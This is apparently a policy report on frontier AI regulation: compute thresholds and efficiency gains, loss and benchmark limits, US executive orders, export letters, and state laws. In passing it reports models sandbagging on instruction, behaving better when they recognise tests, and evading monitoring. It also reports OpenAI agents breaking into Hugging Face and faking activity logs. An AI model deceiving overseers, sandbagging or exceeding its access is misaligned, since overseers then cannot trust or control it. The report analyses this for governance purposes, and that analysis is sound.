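Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the opposite effect. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same point on it. Their model is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its training methods. The estimates of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

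At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two. The table compares this with older estimates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold in seven years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a more recent estimate that compute needs fall about threefold a year.

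| Estimate | Yearly gain | 10^26 FLOP after one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 5.8×10^25 | 3.4×10^25 | About 4 years |
| Estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify* | 3-fold | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, upper end | 50-fold | 2×10^24 | 4×10^22 | 7 months |

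The lower end of Ho and colleagues' range is no gain. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, a result the researchers distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Even at fourfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^25 in 20 months. The estimate also leaves out distilled models, which can reach a given ability with even less compute of their own.

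### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic showed that frontier models can already fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that some of them had advanced the frontier and many had used much less. Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even without limiting the pace of its own research.

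California's SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic therefore has no legal duty to publish a report for a Claude model that advances the frontier with less compute, though in practice it publishes system cards. If none of its models exceeded the threshold, the law would not apply to the company. The same will be true in New York and Illinois, and the audits Illinois requires need not cover models below the threshold either.

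The gap in the FRONTIER Act bill would matter more, because the Commerce Secretary could not use its emergency orders against a dangerous model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP. The EU is in a better position, since a model just below 10^26 FLOP is still far above its threshold. Executive Order 14409 doesn't use compute, so the disclosure doesn't affect it.

The word "most" means that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) considered the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more, and guessed that Fable 5 used about 3×10^26. The figures include reinforcement learning, but Anthropic may not have counted the generation of synthetic data, which the European Commission's rules require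 developers to count. The figures also don't cover other companies.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish goes too far in saying that reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). California officials said instead that the break-in did not meet the law's definition of an incident. The models involved were OpenAI's, and McCandlish himself says that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use.

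### The forecasts so far

In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* started from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. It forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 81 above 10^26. In May 2026, CSIS reported an Epoch AI count of three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

A model's training compute doesn't shrink, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP can't have fallen from 30 to 18. The two counts must have used different criteria. The number above 10^26 FLOP had grown by one in a year. To go from three in May 2026 to 81 by the end of 2028, it would have to triple roughly every ten months.

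Either developers are training fewer very large models than the forecasters expected, or they are training them without publishing the figures. Anthropic's disclosure supports the first explanation for one company. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP, but now thinks several of them took less than a third of that. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, outside counts are missing many models. A legislature would have to ask the developers to find out how many models its threshold covered.

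### Who can change the number

| Means | Who decides | How fast | Direction | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU AI Act) | European Commission | Three to six months of scrutiny after adoption | Up or down | European Parliament or the Council |
| Yearly recommendation (SB 53) | California legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Usually a year or more | Up or down | Either house, or the governor by veto |
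| Rulemaking (FRONTIER Act bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No deadline in the sponsors' summary | Up only | Courts, or Congress by passing a law |
| Relative threshold | Nobody, once the law fixes the formula | As soon as someone trains a larger model | Up only | In effect, a developer that hides its largest run |
| Sunset clause | The legislature | On the expiry date | Up, down or no threshold | Anyone able to stop a renewal |

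The Commission has the most useful power because it can change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI training, suggests that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. An expert panel could make that judgement quickly if it had the compute figures, but developers usually keep them secret. McCandlish concedes that publishing Anthropic's figures puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

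California's process is slow because the Department of Technology can only give advice. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature passed a bill in autumn 2027, the new threshold would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect would by then take 2.8×10^24 FLOP.

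According to the law firm Goodwin, the department must consider, among other things, similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. Goodwin's list doesn't include foreign laws such as the AI Act, but the department must also take input from academics, companies and others, who could raise it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its 10^26 threshold would be a reason to leave California's unchanged.

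The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Under Secretary could increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk". If dangerous models were falling below the 10^26 compute threshold, only Congress could lower it to reach their developers. The restriction addresses a reasonable concern by protecting small companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. A power to lower only the compute threshold would be risky for start-ups in the bill's lowest tier, but Congress could limit the change to large developers.

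A relative threshold, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, would keep the number of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year under such a rule from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. But companies hide how much compute they use, so developers could not be sure whether the law covered them. If the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would appear to be 10^26, but a competitor's secret run of 3×10^27 would have raised it to 3×10^26. The rule would also exempt a small, efficient model just because another company had trained an enormous one.

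Sunset clauses force a legislature to revisit the threshold, but the duties lapse if it can't agree, which favors companies that would prefer no duties. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no sunset clause for the law or its thresholds. A safer sunset clause would lower the threshold automatically on a fixed date unless legislators voted to keep the current one.

### The argument over 10^25

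Anthropic treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

An Anthropic draft of a federal bill with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress by October. Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates also attacked the draft, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise it.

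Sacks is right that a 10^25 run will get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a run that Heim and Koessler estimate costs $7 million now would cost about $1.9 million in five years, which plenty of start-ups could afford. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would spare them the heavier duties, but the law would also need a spending test to cover well-funded laboratories with no revenue.

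Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help only temporarily. On the sixfold estimate, better training methods would offset the tenfold reduction in 15 months.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% every time, its loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 25%, the loss is about 1.39. Perplexity, another way to express the same quantity, would be 2 and 4 in these examples.

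Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits on loss and to stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Loss is useful for this because it reflects broad ability in a single number, doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements in training methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

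*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit, the first being that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

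| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | On Epoch AI's May 2026 list above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Going by Epoch AI's list, the American compute threshold has the same flaw.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by adjusting the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so nobody would complain. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity. They think auditors would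 notice anything so blatant but might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or an improvement. They still favour a limit, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time.

The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. His evidence is that, among four Claude models that went through the same later training, those with stronger pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

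These objections are strongest against a limit that developers may not cross. If a low loss only triggered a report to the government and some tests, a developer would have much less reason to distort the loss figure or redesign its training. Regulators would still need one set of test texts for all developers. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its figure of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set.

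### Benchmark indices

An index of benchmark scores would reflect gains from reinforcement learning as well as from better pretraining. Kaplan also considers it harder to game, since a company that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. Lying is a serious possibility, because a model can underperform on purpose when its developer tells it to.

The number is also less precise than a legal threshold needs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, the company and the regulator could both cite the index to support their positions. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses, point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight, so whoever chose the benchmarks would have a lot of influence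 over which models the law covered. A high overall score is also weak evidence of a particular danger. Claude models, for example, have tended to be better at coding and worse at vision than their overall scores predict.

Kaplan would combine an index with pretraining loss, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the strongest unreleased models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of the work on new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. None of these measures is available before training starts, so compute or spending would still have to trigger duties that apply during a run.

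## How US federal duties were imposed, withdrawn and partly replaced

Since October 2023, two presidents have used executive orders, a proposed regulation, testing agreements and a licensing letter to oversee frontier AI models. Congress wrote none of these, so the White House could impose a reporting duty, drop it and partly replace it in less than three years without a vote. A future president could undo the replacement just as quickly.

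### A reporting duty based on a Cold War law

An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only by drawing on a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make sure industry produced what the military needed. One section of the Act lets the government collect information from companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to survey defence suppliers, and refusing to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

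The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that Biden had based the testing and reporting duties on a Cold War-era law about national defence, although worries about broader "societal harms", such as algorithmic discrimination and job displacement, had driven the order. This mismatch exists in the order as a whole, but the reporting duties themselves covered biological weapons, software exploitation and the protection of model weights, which are obviously connected with defence.

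The objection that the duty was really safety regulation is harder to answer. The government can learn from a survey of tank-part makers whether it can get enough tanks, but a company's red-teaming results show whether a product is dangerous. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. The administration could reply that it only asked for information and left companies free to train and sell what they liked. That makes the duty easier to defend than a licence would have been, but no court ruled on it while the order was in force.

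The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The day after that deadline, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was about to begin. White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Companies had committed to certain categories of test but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so officials might not have been able to compare their results.

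The public knows little about what companies filed. The bureau ran a pilot survey in early 2024 but did not publish which companies answered or what they said. Outsiders can't judge whether officials learned anything from the reports that wasn't in the companies' own system cards. Confidentiality was reasonable for details of weight security, but it left defenders of the reporting duty with no results to cite when a new president wanted to end that duty.

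The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed turning these first requests into a standing quarterly duty by amending the bureau's rules on industrial surveys. The bureau published the proposal on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. In its announcement, the bureau called the information vital for ensuring that the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse.

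According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), owners would have had to report any cluster that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and had connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster. That takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed the European Commission uses for them. The rule would therefore not have covered the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example until someone planned a training run above 10^26 operations on it. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, questioned the reliance on computing thresholds.

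Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president, and the Bureau of Industry and Security never issued a final rule. The bureau doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal either, since a February 2026 copy of its listing still describes it as a proposed rule. A proposed rule isn't binding, so withdrawing it would change nothing in practice.

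### What ended in January 2025 and what continued

President Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. This ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports on models and computing clusters, so developers could stop preparing them. Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing officials to review what agencies had already done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. He needed the second order because revoking an instruction doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it.

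The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and Trump has used it himself. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), issued in September, changes which officials exercise certain powers under the Act, as did an earlier order in March. A president could require the AI reports again by signing a new order under the Act, provided Congress keeps renewing the parts that expire.

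The AI Safety Institute also survived. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already had authority to study measurement and standards, so the institute did not depend on Biden's order. Renamed CAISI, it kept its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said it had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, a period that includes parts of both administrations.

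NIST's guidance also remained available. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order, and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary, so they imposed no duty for Trump to revoke. In its July 2025 AI plan, his administration asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but not to withdraw it. California's SB 53 has since given such guidance a little legal weight by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks.

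Companies kept testing their models and publishing safety frameworks, as they had promised at the White House and in Seoul. A president can't revoke a company's promise, but the company can weaken it at any time, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its thresholds.

Most importantly, the government lost advance notice. CAISI learns about a model when the developer chooses to offer it. Under the reporting duty, officials would also have learned about above-threshold training runs for models that developers meant to keep to themselves.

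### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

For more than a year, the federal government did not replace the duties that Trump had revoked. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed its vulnerability-finding model Mythos and declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government had no established process for reviewing this private company's decision, which had large consequences for national security.

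Some officials began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the US medicines regulator. The order they drafted in May was much milder. It let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to America's lead over China.

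Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the May draft. The maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14, and consultation with NIST would go through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly to NIST's director. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because Trump signed practically the same document. The 60 days that Sacks and his allies removed still matter to a company racing its competitors, though less than they would if access were compulsory.

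The administration publicly justified the order on security grounds. According to the White House text, advanced AI strengthens the country but raises "new national security considerations", and officials should work with industry so that "the best and most secure technology" reaches users quickly.

Developers had reasons to cooperate. Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies on the approach for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so it began roughly two weeks after disclosing Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the administration to codify a review process because they disliked case-by-case reviews. A known procedure lets a company plan a launch. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says other developers faced an immediate decision about whether, when and on what terms to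 take part.

Senator Bernie Sanders criticized the order as voluntary and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected by contrast to "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over much more than security. Sanders was right that the order gives officials no power to compel a developer, but they had other ways to apply pressure, so Thierer's fear soon looked reasonable.

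Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the Biden administration's push for accountability as voluntary as well. Biden's testing agreements were voluntary, but his reporting duty was compulsory. Trump's June 2026 order changed his own policy considerably but did not restore what he had revoked.

### The licensing letter of June 2026

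The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, put far more pressure on developers than the order did. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). When Secretary Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

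The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies exporting semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

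The department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this worry a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. It is hard to see why a risk of Chinese spying, though a good reason to keep a model out of China, should require a licence for a lawyer in Canada.

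The letter does not legally contradict the ban on mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409, though it appears to. The ban begins with the words "Nothing in this section", so it limits only how officials may read the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause of the order preserves the powers that other laws give to departments, and a third prevents anyone from suing the government on the basis of the order. Anthropic could not have relied on the ban in court.

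The letter also affected OpenAI, which never received one. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The think tank argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

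The green light is the best evidence for this view, since a company in a truly voluntary scheme wouldn't need one. But the delay lasted only 12 days, and nobody knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had launched without waiting. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

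Its other complaint is that officials work from rules nobody else can read. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details of the early-access framework, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way, which would make it more familiar to the companies that CAISI tests. Companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without having read the framework.

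Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria outsiders can't examine. Cato and the Center for American Progress agree on this despite disagreeing about most regulation, which makes the objection hard to dismiss as partisan.

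### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a published figure | Cyber capability above a classified level |
| What developers do | Report on training plans, security and test results | Offer access to the model for up to 30 days, if they choose |
| When it applies | From the planning of a training run | Before trusted partners get the model |
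| Main agency | Commerce Department | National Security Agency for the threshold; Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments for the framework |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential reports | Classified benchmarks, unpublished framework |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary; the order cites no specific statute that could compel developers |
| Status | Revoked after 448 days | In force |

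Biden's order required developers to report on their models but not to hand them over. Trump's order lets officials test a model if its developer agrees. The National Security Agency could have learned from the reports which large models were coming, and access to the models would have let the Commerce Department check the reports.

Publishing the threshold of 10^26 operations in the proposed rule also allowed companies and critics such as Omaar to dispute it. Nobody outside the process can dispute the National Security Agency's threshold, because it is classified.

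### How long each instrument lasts

| Instrument | Example | How it ends | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Executive Orders 14110 and 14409 | The president signs another order | Trump revoked the first after 448 days |
| Letter to one company | The letter to Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary withdraws it | Lutnick did so after 18 days |
| Proposed regulation | The 2024 reporting rule | The agency abandons it | Never took effect |
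| Final regulation | The AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | The agency issues another regulation, a court strikes the rule down or Congress overrides it | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it after four months |
| Testing agreement | CAISI's agreements with developers | Either side leaves | The first two date from August 2024 |
| Statute | Defense Production Act; Export Control Reform Act | Congress repeals it or lets it expire | Presidents of both parties have used the first |

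The testing agreements have lasted longer than any other instrument created for AI. They outlived the order Biden signed ten months before the first agreement, partly because they are voluntary. A developer gets expert testers and the government gets an early look at the model, so neither has had much reason to leave. But the agreements don't allow the government to test a model if its developer refuses.

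A president can end any duty that exists only in an executive order by signing another order, without giving a reason or taking comments. This applies to every part of Executive Order 14409, including its ban on mandatory licensing. A letter to a single company is even easier to issue and withdraw. Withdrawing the letter may also prevent a ruling on whether it was lawful, because courts generally don't decide challenges to orders that are no longer in force. The Commerce Department could then claim the same doubtful power over the next model.

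A final regulation is harder to remove than an executive order. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the reporting rule would have rested on both Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. If the bureau had finished the rule, it could have remained in effect after Trump revoked the order, until the bureau repealed it through a new rulemaking. Congress could also have cancelled it in early 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which allows recent regulations to be overturned by a simple majority with the president's signature.

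The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a final regulation is poorly protected against a president who opposes it. The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2025, under the Biden administration. It expanded worldwide licensing for advanced chips and covered the weights of certain closed models. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department told its enforcement staff to ignore the new requirements and promised a regulation to rescind them. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* describes the transition away from the rule as still unfinished in March 2026, when the department withdrew a draft of its next chip rule. An unenforced rule has little practical effect, although a company that ignores it risks enforcement by a later administration.

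Only Congress can give the testing centre a permanent place in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, up from at most $10 million for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount.

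Under such a law, a president could no longer abolish the centre unilaterally. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, because authorising funding doesn't provide it. The law also might not protect the centre's public role. That same month, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, which they could do without closing the centre or breaking an agreement.

Compulsory duties need a different kind of statute from the ones both presidents have used. The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information, and the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports. Neither requires the government to oversee AI models, so a president can choose not to use these powers. The FRONTIER Act would place duties directly on developers, and only another act of Congress could repeal them, though the Commerce Department would still decide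 how strictly to enforce them.

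## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

Congress has not imposed duties on frontier developers, so their binding obligations in the United States come from state law. Legislators in California and New York gave up most of their stricter original provisions to get those laws signed. Several members of Congress now want to replace what remains with a national rule. A valid federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption.

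### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes the earlier bill's main requirements. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, and outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

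The shutdown duty applied to training runs and to copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its model's weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless purposes, and that it did not cover small models that might be just as dangerous.

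The last of these objections calls for a wider law, while the others call for a milder or better-targeted one. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It was much milder, but it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still did not cover small models.

### How SB 53 shrank

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built SB 53 around disclosure. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection toughened it by adding annual outside audits from 2030, but also exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. In a second analysis in September, the committee listed a dozen ways amendments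 had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the final amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No duty |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release | Developer must explain a decision to release | Large developers summarise their risk assessments |
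| Outside audits | Required | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | None; the bill used training cost | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Who can change the definitions | State regulators | Attorney general | Legislature |
| Theft of weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |

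The change to the incident definition mattered within a year. The July text required a developer to report a model that deceived the developer to get around its monitoring, unless the deception came in a test designed to provoke it. The final text added that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. That was the hardest element to establish when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the July text, faking activity logs would probably have been enough to require a report.

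Another amendment limited the law to models above the compute threshold. Under the July version, a developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released. Anthropic, for example, would have had to publish reports for its smaller Claude models too if it had trained any model above the threshold.

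Some late changes broadened the law. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They also added lighter duties for developers with little revenue. The start-up in the earlier example, which earned $30 million last year, would have been exempt under the $100 million threshold but now has to publish basic reports.

The final text also stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and Congress may similarly stop the state from doing so.

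### New York cuts back and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in computing, which would have closed part of the distillation loophole that California left open.

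Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and the rule on distilled models, and replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

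The June version also defined an incident more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul's version uses California's definition, so a developer in New York will have less to report than the legislature first intended. It keeps New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and adds an office in the state's financial regulator.

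Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill to satisfy Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect companies' confidential information. Legislators also barred private lawsuits and required large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of running the scheme.

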